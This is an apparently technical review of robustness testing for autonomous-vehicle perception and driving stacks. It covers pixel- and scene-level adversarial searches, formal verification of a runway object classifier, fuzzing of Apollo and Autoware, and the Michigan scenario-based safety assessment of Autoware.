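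The disturbances found by the search darkened the lines at the edges of the taxiway until they were hard to make out, which suggests that the network relied on those lines. The disturbances also had the largest effect when the plane crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When Julian and colleagues repeated them from other starting points along the taxiway, the plane reached the edge only in runs where it crossed the centreline in a gap.

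The scene-level tests of Boeing's network also found that it depended on a few painted lines, since it failed at the runway crossing, where the markings were hidden. But neither search could easily have found the other's failures. The plane's shadow, which disrupted Boeing's network, probably darkens the runway by much more than 0.04, so it would fall outside a pixel-level search with that limit. A scene-level search that varies only the time of day, the weather and the starting position cannot darken the edge lines without changing the rest of the image.

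### Both searches on the same networks

Zeng and colleagues compared the two searches on two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34. They used a differentiable renderer, which calculates how each scene parameter affects each pixel, so the same search method works on both pixels and scenes. The table shows how often the search caused an error in 233 images that both networks had classified correctly.

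| What the search could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% |
| Surface directions, lighting and material | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The search over surface directions has a high success rate because the renderer stores a separate direction for every pixel, which makes the search close to a pixel-level one. Lighting and material each affect many pixels at once, so searches over them have much less freedom.

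A second experiment used Blender, a more realistic renderer, and varied 14 parameters for lighting, colour, position and rotation. The pixel-level search caused errors in 99 of 102 images for AlexNet and in all 102 for ResNet-34, while the scene-level search caused errors in 14 and 6, respectively.

These figures make scene changes look less harmful than they are. To compare the searches on equal terms, Zeng and colleagues limited how much each could change the image. In the first experiment, no pixel could change by more than 18 of 255 brightness levels. Turning a car by 30 degrees exceeds that limit along its whole outline, so the comparison excluded most of the changes that matter on a road. It shows that nearly invisible scene changes rarely cause errors.

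Jain and colleagues limited the change to the scene parameters instead, and their search reduced a classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%, mainly by rotating the objects. Random changes also cause many errors when the scene can vary enough. Random rotations of up to 17 degrees reduced accuracy to 83.0%, and random rotations of up to 43 degrees reduced it to 58.2%.

A moving vehicle's view keeps changing, so an error matters more if it persists across views. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) searched for lighting that would make a classifier mislabel an object from five views. That lighting caused errors in 64.2% of all the views they tested, compared with 3.6% for small changes to the object's shape computed in the same way. Errors caused by pixel-level perturbations can also persist. In *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), small perturbations shifted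 the steering of three driving networks by 3.5 to 29 degrees on average over recorded drives.

### Whether robustness carries over

Engineers can make a network more robust to pixel-level perturbations with adversarial training, in which they generate harmful perturbations during training and teach the network to respond correctly despite them. If adversarial training also protected the network against scene changes, engineers could avoid much of the work of building scenes.

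Training against pixel-level perturbations seems to offer little protection against unusual viewpoints. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) also reports the test of 40 classifiers on difficult viewpoints mentioned earlier, which included networks trained this way. These did poorly, and the best of the 40, a large network with a different kind of training, scored 29.4%. A smaller network trained on difficult viewpoints scored 75.5%. That score is probably inflated, because the test images appear to show the same 1,000 objects as the training set, and the network had trained on nine tenths of those objects. On videos of five types of real object, viewpoint training raised another network's accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.5 points.

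A classifier's accuracy under colour changes depends on the kind of perturbation used in training. The table shows the accuracy of two versions of a classifier from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025).

| Change to the test images | Trained against ℓ2 | Trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| ℓ2 perturbation | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| ℓ∞ perturbation | 7.6% | 58.4% |
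| Recolouring | 33.9% | 67.8% |
| Snow | 89.3% | 83.3% |

Training against ℓ2 perturbations did not even protect the classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations. The version trained against ℓ∞ perturbations was much more robust to recolouring than the ℓ2 version. Snow barely affected either version, so it was probably too mild to test them. It is unclear how much of this robustness came from adversarial training, because there are no scores from an ordinary network for comparison.

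Weather remains difficult even for methods designed to handle it. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 39.2%. They found that the network's first layers became less robust as training went on, and resetting those layers to an earlier state raised accuracy to 43.1%, or 46.5% with strong data augmentation. ImageNet-C applies its effects to finished photographs, so it only approximates a change in the scene.

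Training on altered scenes can help with real photographs. Liu and colleagues photographed oranges under 500 projected lighting patterns. A network with ordinary training recognized the oranges in 4.6% of the photographs. Adding 100 images rendered under random lighting to the training data raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 rendered under lighting chosen to cause errors raised it to 65.8%. The researchers argue that adversarial training on pixels protects a network only against unrealistic images. But they did not test a network trained that way, and oranges alone are a narrow test.

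### Proofs for a runway object classifier

Pixel-level perturbations have the advantage of being simple enough for mathematical proof. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, verified a prototype Airbus network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft. The network labels each 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It was correct on 1,145 of 1,342 test images, and the researchers tried to prove that small changes to those 1,145 would not alter its label.

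They considered three types of change. Noise changes each pixel independently by up to a given amount. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level by the same factor, so a size of 0.1 means a factor between 0.9 and 1.1.

For each image and type of change, Marabou proves that no change up to the given size alters the answer, finds one that does, or runs out of time. The researchers allowed over six hours per query and 80 hours per image for noise and brightness, and 48 images exceeded the per-image limit.

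| Change | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. For brightness, the direction of this result follows from the definitions. Noise of up to 0.1 includes changing every pixel by the same 0.1, so a network cannot be more robust to noise than to brightness changes of the same size. The size of the gap, 14 images against 1,073, is the informative part.

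Brightness and contrast each have a single parameter, as many scene changes do, and Marabou decided almost every query in which only one of the two varied. Most scene changes, however, have no usable formula for the resulting image, as with those rendered in X-Plane. A passing cloud may dim the whole runway fairly evenly, but the brightness and contrast proofs do not cover a shadow that darkens only part of it.

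The proofs also apply to one image at a time, so they do not show that an aircraft would taxi safely. They may still be useful in certification. Elboher and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is likely to accept verification of neural networks as one way to meet its requirements, although it considers current tools limited.

### Which failures matter more

Many researchers consider scene-level failures more important because they can arise without anyone intending them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that natural data varies in ways that small pixel changes cannot capture, such as a street before and after snowfall. The taxiing results support this view, since a shadow crosses the runway every clear afternoon, but random noise did not push the plane off the taxiway.

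The argument is weaker for scene-level searches with very many parameters. Liu and colleagues changed objects' shapes by moving more than 10,000 points on their surfaces. Such a precise combination of tiny dents is about as unlikely to occur by chance as a harmful pattern of pixels. A failure matters most when it requires only a few parameters to take particular values and those values are common.

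One defence of pixel-level analysis is that real cameras produce noise, which Elboher and colleagues attribute to sources including sensor heat, electronics and low light. A proof that a network withstands the worst possible noise of a given size also covers random noise of that size. A counterexample is much weaker evidence of a practical problem, because the verifier searches for a pattern that causes an error. Ordinary noise of the same size might not cause an error on any of the 829 images with counterexamples at 0.1.

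A stronger reason to keep pixel-level analysis is that it can produce proofs, while a scene-level search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. Scene-level guarantees are possible but have more conditions. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* describes one for viewpoints. The method averages a classifier's outputs over many random viewpoints close to the original. If one label has a clear lead, the averaged classifier will, with high probability, keep that label within a calculated range of viewpoints. The guarantee covers only this averaged classifier and depends on an accurate 3D model of the object.

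Renderers also introduce errors, and a network may respond to these instead of the intended change. The renderer that Liu and colleagues built ignores shiny surfaces and light that bounces between objects, and it treats every light source as distant. They warn that neural renderers tend to reproduce the style of their training images. Zeng and colleagues used a neural renderer and call it imperfect. A pixel-level search on real photographs avoids this problem because it needs no renderer.

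## Fuzzing campaigns on the Apollo and Autoware driving stacks

In a driving stack, the hand-written code around the neural network can also cause a crash. To find such failures, researchers test whole stacks by fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly mutates earlier test cases and keeps those that came closest to a failure. They usually test Autoware and Apollo, an open-source stack from the Chinese company Baidu. Both stacks combine learned perception with mainly hand-written planning and control.

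Fuzzing campaigns on Apollo and Autoware have produced hundreds of simulated collisions. When researchers traced the cause, they usually found a mistake in hand-written code rather than an error by a trained network. This is limited evidence that the networks are reliable, because the failures a fuzzer finds depend on which inputs it changes and which outcomes it rewards.

### One fuzzing cycle

*Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveFuzz, a fuzzer that connects a driving stack to the CARLA simulator. It begins with a seed scenario, which consists of a map, a starting point and a destination, in sunny weather with no other traffic. The researchers prepared 40 seeds on city streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts, and kept only those that the stack could complete without a violation.

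In each cycle, DriveFuzz adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch of road. It then makes several variants of the scenario by changing the new element or the weather. Some of the added road users obey the traffic rules, while others change lanes at set times, stand still or head straight for their destination regardless of traffic. To keep the situations physically possible, DriveFuzz limits vehicles to 20 mph and pedestrians to 6 mph, and starts them at least a few metres apart.

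CARLA simulates each version with the complete stack controlling the ego vehicle. A run takes 150 seconds on average, so a fuzzer can't waste many of them. The oracle stops the run and reports a failure if the ego vehicle hits something, breaks the speed limit, leaves its lane, runs a red light or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason.

If nothing goes wrong, the run still provides feedback for the search. DriveFuzz scores the quality of the driving:

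score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/d)

A, B and T count the simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. O and U count the frames in which the car turns more or less sharply than its steering should produce. The variable d is the smallest distance to another road user, and c is an adjustable weight. DriveFuzz keeps the version with the lowest score and adds another element to it in the next cycle.

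The weight c strongly affects which runs the search keeps. Suppose c = 1 and distances are in metres. A run with four frames of hard braking and a smallest distance of 2 m scores −4.5, while a smooth run that misses a pedestrian by 0.5 m scores −2. The search would then keep the run with hard braking and discard the near miss.

In six-hour tests on Autoware, DriveFuzz recorded an average of 19 violations with this feedback and 10 without it. Fuzzers for ordinary software usually measure how much of the program's code a test runs, but this measure was of little use for Autoware because it levelled off at about 32% while the car continued to show new behaviour.

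### Bugs in Autoware

An earlier fuzzer, AV-Fuzzer (2020), tested Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. It varied the speeds and lane changes of two nearby vehicles and searched for runs in which they came close to the ego vehicle. As Kim and colleagues summarize the results, AV-Fuzzer found five types of crash:

- Apollo hit a vehicle that was overtaking it.
- Apollo hit another vehicle while cutting in.
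- Apollo hit a vehicle that cut in.
- Apollo ran into the back of a vehicle that braked suddenly.
- Apollo mistook two adjacent vehicles for one and hit one of them.

Only the last description points to a perception error. The others say what the vehicles did but not which module was at fault.

DriveFuzz explored a wider range of situations, and its developers traced the failures to their causes by replaying each recorded run and checking, module by module, where the data first went wrong. In about a week of fuzzing, they found 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent (a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA), and 3 in CARLA itself. One of the Autoware bugs was already known, and the table shows the other 17.

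| Layer | Logic error | Missing feature | Faulty setting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 | 0 | Misses small objects on the road |
| Perception and localization | 6 | 0 | 0 | Loses track of the car's position under bridges |
| Planning | 6 | 2 | 0 | Raises the target speed above the set limit on certain roads |
| Control | 1 | 0 | 1 | Keeps driving after reaching the destination |
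| Total | 14 | 2 | 1 | |

The bugs in Behavior Agent follow a similar pattern, with eight logic errors, four missing features and one faulty setting. Kim and colleagues attribute none of the 30 new bugs in the two systems to a trained network. Even the perception bugs are mostly conventional. For example, Autoware detected traffic lights, stop signs and speed limit signs but failed to attach the labels it needed to respond to them.

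Other evidence suggests that the networks did not cause the bugs. Kim and colleagues checked which features of the scene mattered for 11 bugs involving obstacles or other road users. The object's colour and the weather made no difference to any of them, whereas SqueezeDet's errors had often depended on such features.

The researchers' categories don't include errors by trained models. The researchers classify the failure to detect small objects as a logic error in the software that combines camera and lidar data, but a detector that misses small objects could cause the same failure. They also give no version number for Autoware, so it is unclear how many of the bugs remain in version 2.0.0.

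### Three failures step by step

One bug made Autoware stop permanently at the foot of a steep hill. While the car still pointed downwards, its lidar registered the flat road ahead as an obstacle. The perception software did not check this data and reported an object across the whole road, so the planner stopped the car and never found a way past. Autoware's developers confirmed the bug, but it occurs only where a slope of more than 30 degrees (a 58% gradient) flattens abruptly, and ordinary roads are far less steep.

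Another bug caused collisions with vehicles that cut in. The lidar registered the vehicle and the perception software recognized it, but the planner ignored it and issued no command to stop. A test of the detector alone would have passed. The bug appeared only when the other vehicle ended up within a metre of Autoware's front bumper, so braking might not have prevented every collision.

A third failure occurred when Autoware turned at a junction partly blocked by a stationary obstacle. The perception software measured the distance to the obstacle from the centre of the car. The planner then used this distance as if the car were a single point, and the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle. Either module could have allowed for the car's size.

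Kim and colleagues repeated this turn with the obstacle in different positions. The car hit the obstacle only when it stood between 14.6 and 15.26 m from the car's starting point, a 66 cm window that a handful of hand-written tests could easily have missed.

### When detection flickers

A fuzzer that favors scenarios in which the driving stack misses objects finds a different set of failures. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) first searched for perception weaknesses in Apollo 7.0 and then checked whether they led to crashes. Apollo detects objects with one neural network for camera images and another for lidar data, then merges the results.

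The fuzzer placed one to three vehicles, pedestrians or animals near the car in LGSVL. It mutated a scene by adding, removing, moving, swapping or rotating these objects, or by changing their speed. In most runs, it kept new scenes that activated neurons the previous scene had not. In another 300 runs, it rewarded scenes with more undetected objects. Each run lasted only five seconds and produced about 50 frames of detections.

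With neuron-guided search and both sensors, the median recall was 60%, so in half of the runs Apollo missed at least 40% of objects on average. (Pham and colleagues write that it missed 60%, confusing the share found with the share missed.) Apollo detected cars in a median of 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%, although every object was within sensor range.

The search selected these scenes, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary driving. LGSVL could not simulate radar for Apollo, so Apollo ran without one of its normal sensors.

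To test whether these errors affected driving, the researchers selected runs with missed or falsely detected objects near the car's path and let them continue for up to 45 seconds. They describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four drives that ended in the wrong place. These add up to 13 outcomes, but the researchers report a total of 11 runs, so some runs may be counted twice.

In one of the collisions, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for the person. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over the four seconds before the crash, Apollo detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames. It began detecting the pedestrian reliably again about half a second before the impact, and it braked too late.

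A car at 30 km/h covers about 4 m in half a second but needs about 5 m to stop, even if it brakes immediately at 7 m/s².

The detection error contributed to this crash, but so did the planner, which treated the pedestrian as gone when the detector lost them for a moment. A stack with the same detector might have avoided the collision if it had kept the pedestrian in memory for another second. Parked cars briefly disappearing from the object list had a similar effect in the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

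Another case points more directly to a perception failure. Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected during the turn. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, the collision did not occur. Apollo generally detected the simulator's deer and turkeys less reliably than its pedestrians.

In the four drives that ended in the wrong place, Apollo detected a pedestrian only at close range. It slowed down in time, but then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting. It drifted off its planned path and turned into the wrong lane or, in one case, hit the pavement. Pham and colleagues conclude that failures often result from a chain of errors across several modules.

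Pham and colleagues' results are compatible with those from DriveFuzz because the two campaigns selected runs differently. Pham and colleagues chose runs in which perception had gone wrong, while DriveFuzz rewarded rough driving and near misses, which a poor planner can produce even when it receives correct data. Neither campaign shows what share of all failures begins in a trained network.

### Finding the responsible module

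Tracing such a chain by hand is slow. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* that an experienced researcher often needs half a day or more to understand a single run. They therefore developed a tool that finds the responsible module automatically, and tested it on Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL.

An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software detected her about five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software predicted her path wrongly. An investigator who sees only the wrong prediction cannot tell whether the prediction module was faulty or had received bad data.

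To answer such questions, the tool replaces modules with idealized versions and reruns the test. The simulator supplies the true objects in place of perception, their actual future paths in place of prediction, and the car's true position in place of localization. An idealized control module moves the car exactly along the planned path. Fremont and colleagues had used the same method on TaxiNet when they gave its controller the true position.

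The tool first replaces every module except the planner with an idealized version, because no idealized planner exists. If the violation still occurs, the planner must be responsible. If it disappears, the tool replaces perception, prediction, control and localization one at a time and attributes the violation to the first module whose replacement prevents it.

The next step is to find the faulty output. A module may send 600 or more messages to the others during a one-minute test. For every module except the planner, the tool uses a binary search to find the last moment at which correct output would still have prevented the violation. It replaces all messages from the middle of the run onwards with correct ones, checks whether the violation still occurs, and then continues with the later or earlier half. Ten repetitions are enough to narrow 600 messages down to one. For the planner, the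 tool instead reports the first planned path that breaks a rule.

The tool treats messages from different runs of the same test as equivalent if the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration when the module sent them. It can't match messages by time alone because two runs are never quite identical.

Wan and colleagues evaluated the tool on eight real Apollo bugs, six from the project's code history and two from an earlier fuzzer. It identified the right module and message for all eight, taking 2 to 17 minutes each. However, seven of the bugs were in the planner, so always naming the planner would have given the right module for those seven.

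Tests with deliberately inserted faults measure the tool's accuracy better because they covered all five modules. The tool again identified the right module every time. It also identified the right message for every fault except one of the five control faults, where the message it chose was less than a second from the correct one.

These faults were easier to diagnose than many real failures because each affected only one module. Wan and colleagues assume that a violation has a single faulty module, arguing that two independent faults will rarely coincide because a good automated car can drive up to 18,000 miles before a human has to take over. But the faults in a chain are not independent. In the crash with the flickering pedestrian, the missed detections created the situation in which the planner's short memory mattered. The tool would probably attribute the collision to perception, because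 perfect detection would have prevented it, and engineers might then overlook the planner.

The method is more useful as a first step towards finding the faulty code. In one bug, found earlier by the fuzzer PlanFuzz, Apollo stopped for two obstacles that were entirely outside its lane. Wan and colleagues identified the faulty planning step and compared the code it ran with the code from a successful run, which narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines to 53. Those lines included the check that used the same sideways clearance in every situation.

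### Traffic laws and lane borrowing

Apollo has also failed many tests in which its perception could not have been at fault. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether versions 5.0 and 6.0 obey Chinese traffic law. It ran both versions in LGSVL and, as Baidu recommends, gave them the true positions of all obstacles, so neither version had to detect them.

The researchers translated 24 rules into formal specifications and used robustness values to search for violations. Apollo broke 14 of them. It rushed through yellow lights, or hesitated at them for so long that it crossed on red. It also drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and misjudged the distance to large turning vehicles while overtaking them. In one test it planned a route that made it drive in circles, and it never reached its destination.

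Of the test cases that violated a rule, 173 also caused an accident, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that version 6.0 drives more aggressively because it uses a deep learning model in its decisions, while hand-written code controls version 5.0 completely.

The evidence for this hypothesis about learned planning is weak. The difference between 77 and 96 accidents could easily be due to chance even if all the accidents were independent, and a guided search tends to produce many similar ones. The two versions probably also differ in other ways. To test the hypothesis, the researchers would have to repeat the runs with the learned model in version 6.0 switched off.

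Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, found a planning bug in Apollo 5.0.0 and traced it to the code. The researchers, from Baidu's security team, used a fuzzer that divides the road into one-metre squares and keeps scenarios that make the car drive over new squares. In 40 runs per method in the LGSVL simulator, it found two collisions and a near miss, while AV-Fuzzer found one near miss and random search found nothing.

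In one collision, stationary vehicles stood ahead of Apollo and to its right, so its planner chose to borrow the lane on the left. The planner did not check the type of line between the lanes. It planned a path across a solid double yellow line into the oncoming lane, and the car hit a traffic cone on the line at 11 km/h.

The missing check explains why Apollo crossed the line, but not why it drove into the cone. Apollo could have made the same illegal manoeuvre without hitting the cone if it had detected it and planned around it, so a second error may have contributed. Hu and colleagues report that Baidu confirmed the flaws they found and fixed them in Apollo 6.

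### Recent campaigns

Fuzzers have since become better at finding different kinds of crashes. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL 2021.3 with a two-stage search. The first stage looks for conflicts, in which Apollo and another vehicle reach the same place within three seconds of each other. The second makes small changes to the other vehicles' speeds to turn these conflicts into collisions.

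The researchers compared this method with AV-Fuzzer and a later fuzzer called MOSAT on the same straight road. They also tried two reduced versions of their method. Each search ran 1,600 simulations. They counted only collisions that Apollo caused and sorted them into types by how the vehicles moved.

| Search method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 |
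| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
| Second stage only, with random mutations | 123 | 4 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions as the two-stage search but fewer than half as many types of collision. It rewards small distances between vehicles, so once it has found one dangerous pattern, it keeps producing variations of that pattern. The two-stage search was still finding new types late in the campaign. In one of these, a vehicle started to merge into Apollo's lane, then moved back, and Apollo did not slow down in time.

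On the full map of San Francisco, with random starting positions, the two-stage search found 178 collisions of 13 types. Legend, a fuzzer that uses a language model to build scenarios from accident reports, found 110 collisions of 11 types. Chen and colleagues describe 16 types of collision across both experiments.

These recent results come from tests of Apollo 7.0, which Baidu released in December 2021 and has since followed with version 8.0. One likely reason researchers still use the older version is the simulator. Pham and colleagues describe LGSVL, which LG no longer develops, as the simulator most compatible with Apollo. The 16 types are therefore good evidence about the search method, but some may not occur in current versions of Apollo.

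In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) connected Apollo, Autoware and an end-to-end system to the CARLA simulator. They wanted better starting positions for the other road users, which are hard to choose because there are so many possible combinations. One CARLA map has 372 possible starting points, which allows about 2.5 quadrillion arrangements of the ego vehicle and five others.

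Liang and colleagues' method keeps a group of candidate arrangements. A model trained on earlier runs estimates how dangerous each one is. The method then moves the candidates towards greater danger while pushing similar ones apart, so that they do not all end up at the same failure. The researchers report that this raised the rate of safety violations by up to 27.68% and the diversity of scenarios by 9.6% compared with existing methods.

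### Why violations outnumber bugs

The number of collisions depends heavily on the search method. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the same version of Apollo, on the same road, had collisions in 8% of simulations with the weakest method and 19% with the strongest.

One bug can cause many violations. In an average six-hour test of Autoware, DriveFuzz recorded 19 violations caused by only three bugs, which it triggered in different situations. The same bug can also cause different types of violation. A missing feature in Behavior Agent, for example, led to a collision in some runs and a lane departure in others, depending on what was nearby.

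LawBreaker multiplies violations differently, by counting each way of breaking a rule separately. If a rule requires c whenever a or b is true, then a without c is one violation and b without c is another. Counted this way, the tested rules allow 82 different violations, and a single search found up to 27 of them. This helps engineers see varied failures, but one mistake in the planner could cause several of them.

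Some violations are not clearly the stack's fault. Two of the three bugs behind the 19 violations are missing features. Autoware's planner considers only objects ahead of the car, so it does not evade vehicles approaching from behind or from the side. A planner that did would be safer, but human drivers often cannot avoid such collisions either. To address this problem, Hu and colleagues had their fuzzer determine who was at fault before it saved a collision.

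An oracle can also be stricter than the rule it represents. LawBreaker's specification for yellow lights requires a car to stop even when it is within 3.5 units (presumably metres) of the stop line. A car travelling at 30 km/h cannot stop within 3 m, so driving on may be sensible, but the specification counts it as a violation. Finally, some failures come from the simulator, as with the three CARLA bugs that first looked like mistakes by the driving software.

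Confirmation by developers is a better guide, but it is often incomplete. Autoware's developers had confirmed 8 of the 17 new bugs when Kim and colleagues published their results, and the others were still under review. The confirmed bugs were all logic errors, and they included none of the three bugs that caused the 19 violations.

Sorting collisions by type removes many duplicates, but a type still doesn't correspond to a single bug. Chen and colleagues' types describe how vehicles moved, and one planning error could produce several of them. Crashes of the same type could also come from faults in different modules. For example, Apollo might hit a vehicle that cuts in because it did not detect the vehicle, predicted its path wrongly or braked too late.

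## Cut-ins and other traffic conflicts of graded difficulty

Several of the crashes that fuzzers found in Apollo and Autoware involved a vehicle cutting in. But if a vehicle cuts in close enough, the ego vehicle will hit it no matter how well the ego vehicle drives, so a crash in a cut-in test is a fault only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it.

### When a crash is avoidable

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on the other car at speed v, the gap between them is d, and the ego vehicle takes t seconds to react. The gap shrinks by vt before braking begins. To match the other car's speed in the remaining distance, the ego vehicle must brake at

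a = v² / (2(d − vt))

With a closing speed of 5 m/s and a reaction time of one second, a 10 m gap leaves 5 m for braking. The ego vehicle must then brake at 25/10 = 2.5 m/s², which is moderate. A 6 m gap leaves only 1 m and requires 12.5 m/s², but ordinary tyres on a dry road manage only about 7 m/s². At that limit, the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least about 6.8 m to avoid a collision.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) uses 0.7 seconds for a driver who expects to brake and 1.5 seconds for one who is surprised.

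| Reaction time | Braking needed, 10 m gap | Braking needed, 6 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 0.7 s | 1.9 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 2.5 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | Crash before braking begins |

The formula assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed and that the ego vehicle only brakes. Swerving could avoid some of the remaining crashes, if there is room.

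### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

Researchers at the University of Michigan used required braking to design an independent driving test for automated vehicles. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, the current version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of the university's Mcity test track. Liu, Yan and colleagues published the first results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), and a revised two-part version followed in 2026.

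For the cut-in scenario, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic. Each test case specifies the gap and relative speed when the other car starts to move sideways. They calculated the least braking that would avoid a collision and sorted the cases into five risk levels, based on how hard human drivers braked in the recordings. The table gives the limits from the 2026 version.

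| Risk level | Braking needed | Drivers who braked harder than the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | 80% |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | 10% |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | 1% |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | – |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 m/s² | – |

The tests use only the three middle levels, because trivial cases reveal little and no vehicle could pass the infeasible ones. The definition of required braking doesn't specify a reaction time. If it assumes instant braking, a 6 m gap at a closing speed of 5 m/s counts as medium risk, although a vehicle that takes a second to react could not avoid the crash. The calculation starts when the other car begins to move sideways, before it is in the way, which partly makes up for the missing reaction time.

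Each test case ran three times because results vary between runs. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the scenario.

The 14 scenarios also cover turns, roundabouts, pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles that drift out of their lane. The abstract of the 2025 version says Autoware passed six scenarios, but the introduction says eight. The results table shows six passes and eight failures. The 2026 version also reports six passes, but in a different set of scenarios.

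| Scenario | Cases with a collision (2025) | Collision rate (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 of 51 | 71.2% |
| Car turns left in front of Autoware | 21 of 57 | 55.6% |
| Car turns right in front of Autoware | 39 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Autoware turns left | 0 of 53 | 2.6% |
| Autoware turns right | 11 of 37 | 32.4% |
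| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 78.8% |
| Autoware enters a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 6.7% |
| Car enters a roundabout in front of Autoware | 55 of 74 | 45.9% |

Autoware passed the other four scenarios in both versions: following a car, stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing, avoiding a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light.

The two columns are not quite comparable. The 2026 rates seem to count individual runs, since 2.6% matches 7 of 273 runs but no whole number of the 91 cases. A case with one collision in three runs would count fully in the 2025 rate but only as a third in the 2026 rate.

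That difference cannot explain why the cut-in failures disappeared, because a rate of zero means no collisions in any run. The cases may have become easier, since the 2026 version selected them differently and used only 36 cut-ins, or Autoware may have improved. Autoware now tends to be too cautious. Liu and colleagues found that it overreacted in 81% of cut-in runs, and braking harder than necessary can cause the car behind to hit it.

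To calculate 95% confidence in a pass, the researchers also assume that a vehicle that avoids a collision in one case will avoid it in similar ones. DriveFuzz's results cast doubt on this assumption, because Autoware hit a stationary obstacle only when the obstacle stood within a particular 66 cm of road.

### Late and weak braking

The 2025 version describes two failures in detail. In one, a car turned left across Autoware's path, and Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s². It reacted within a second but never braked harder than 3 m/s², and the cars collided.

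The other failure was much easier to avoid. A pedestrian 14.7 m away stepped into the road where there was no crossing. Autoware began to brake only when very close to the pedestrian, decelerated at no more than 2.5 m/s², and hit them. The 2026 version lists a normal speed of 5 m/s for this scenario. At that speed, even braking this weakly stops the car in 5 m, so Autoware could have waited almost two seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

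Neither failure can be a detection error, because the researchers bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of all road users. They argue that automated vehicles need this kind of test partly because deep learning makes the vehicles' behaviour unpredictable, but their tests did not evaluate Autoware's learned detectors.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on the physical track, using its own sensors. It passed all ten cases in two scenarios that Autoware had failed in simulation, the left-turning car and the pedestrian away from a crossing. Ten cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Autoware faced far more cases in each of these scenarios.

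### Estimating a crash rate

The second part of the assessment estimated how often Autoware would crash in ordinary traffic. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated track among other vehicles, and its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is about a thousandth of that, at 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile.

The researchers made the simulated human drivers fallible by giving each one a small probability of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. They adjusted these probabilities until the crashes resembled those in Michigan's records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, which is very close to the real rate. This match is not an independent check, because the researchers had tuned the simulation with crash data.

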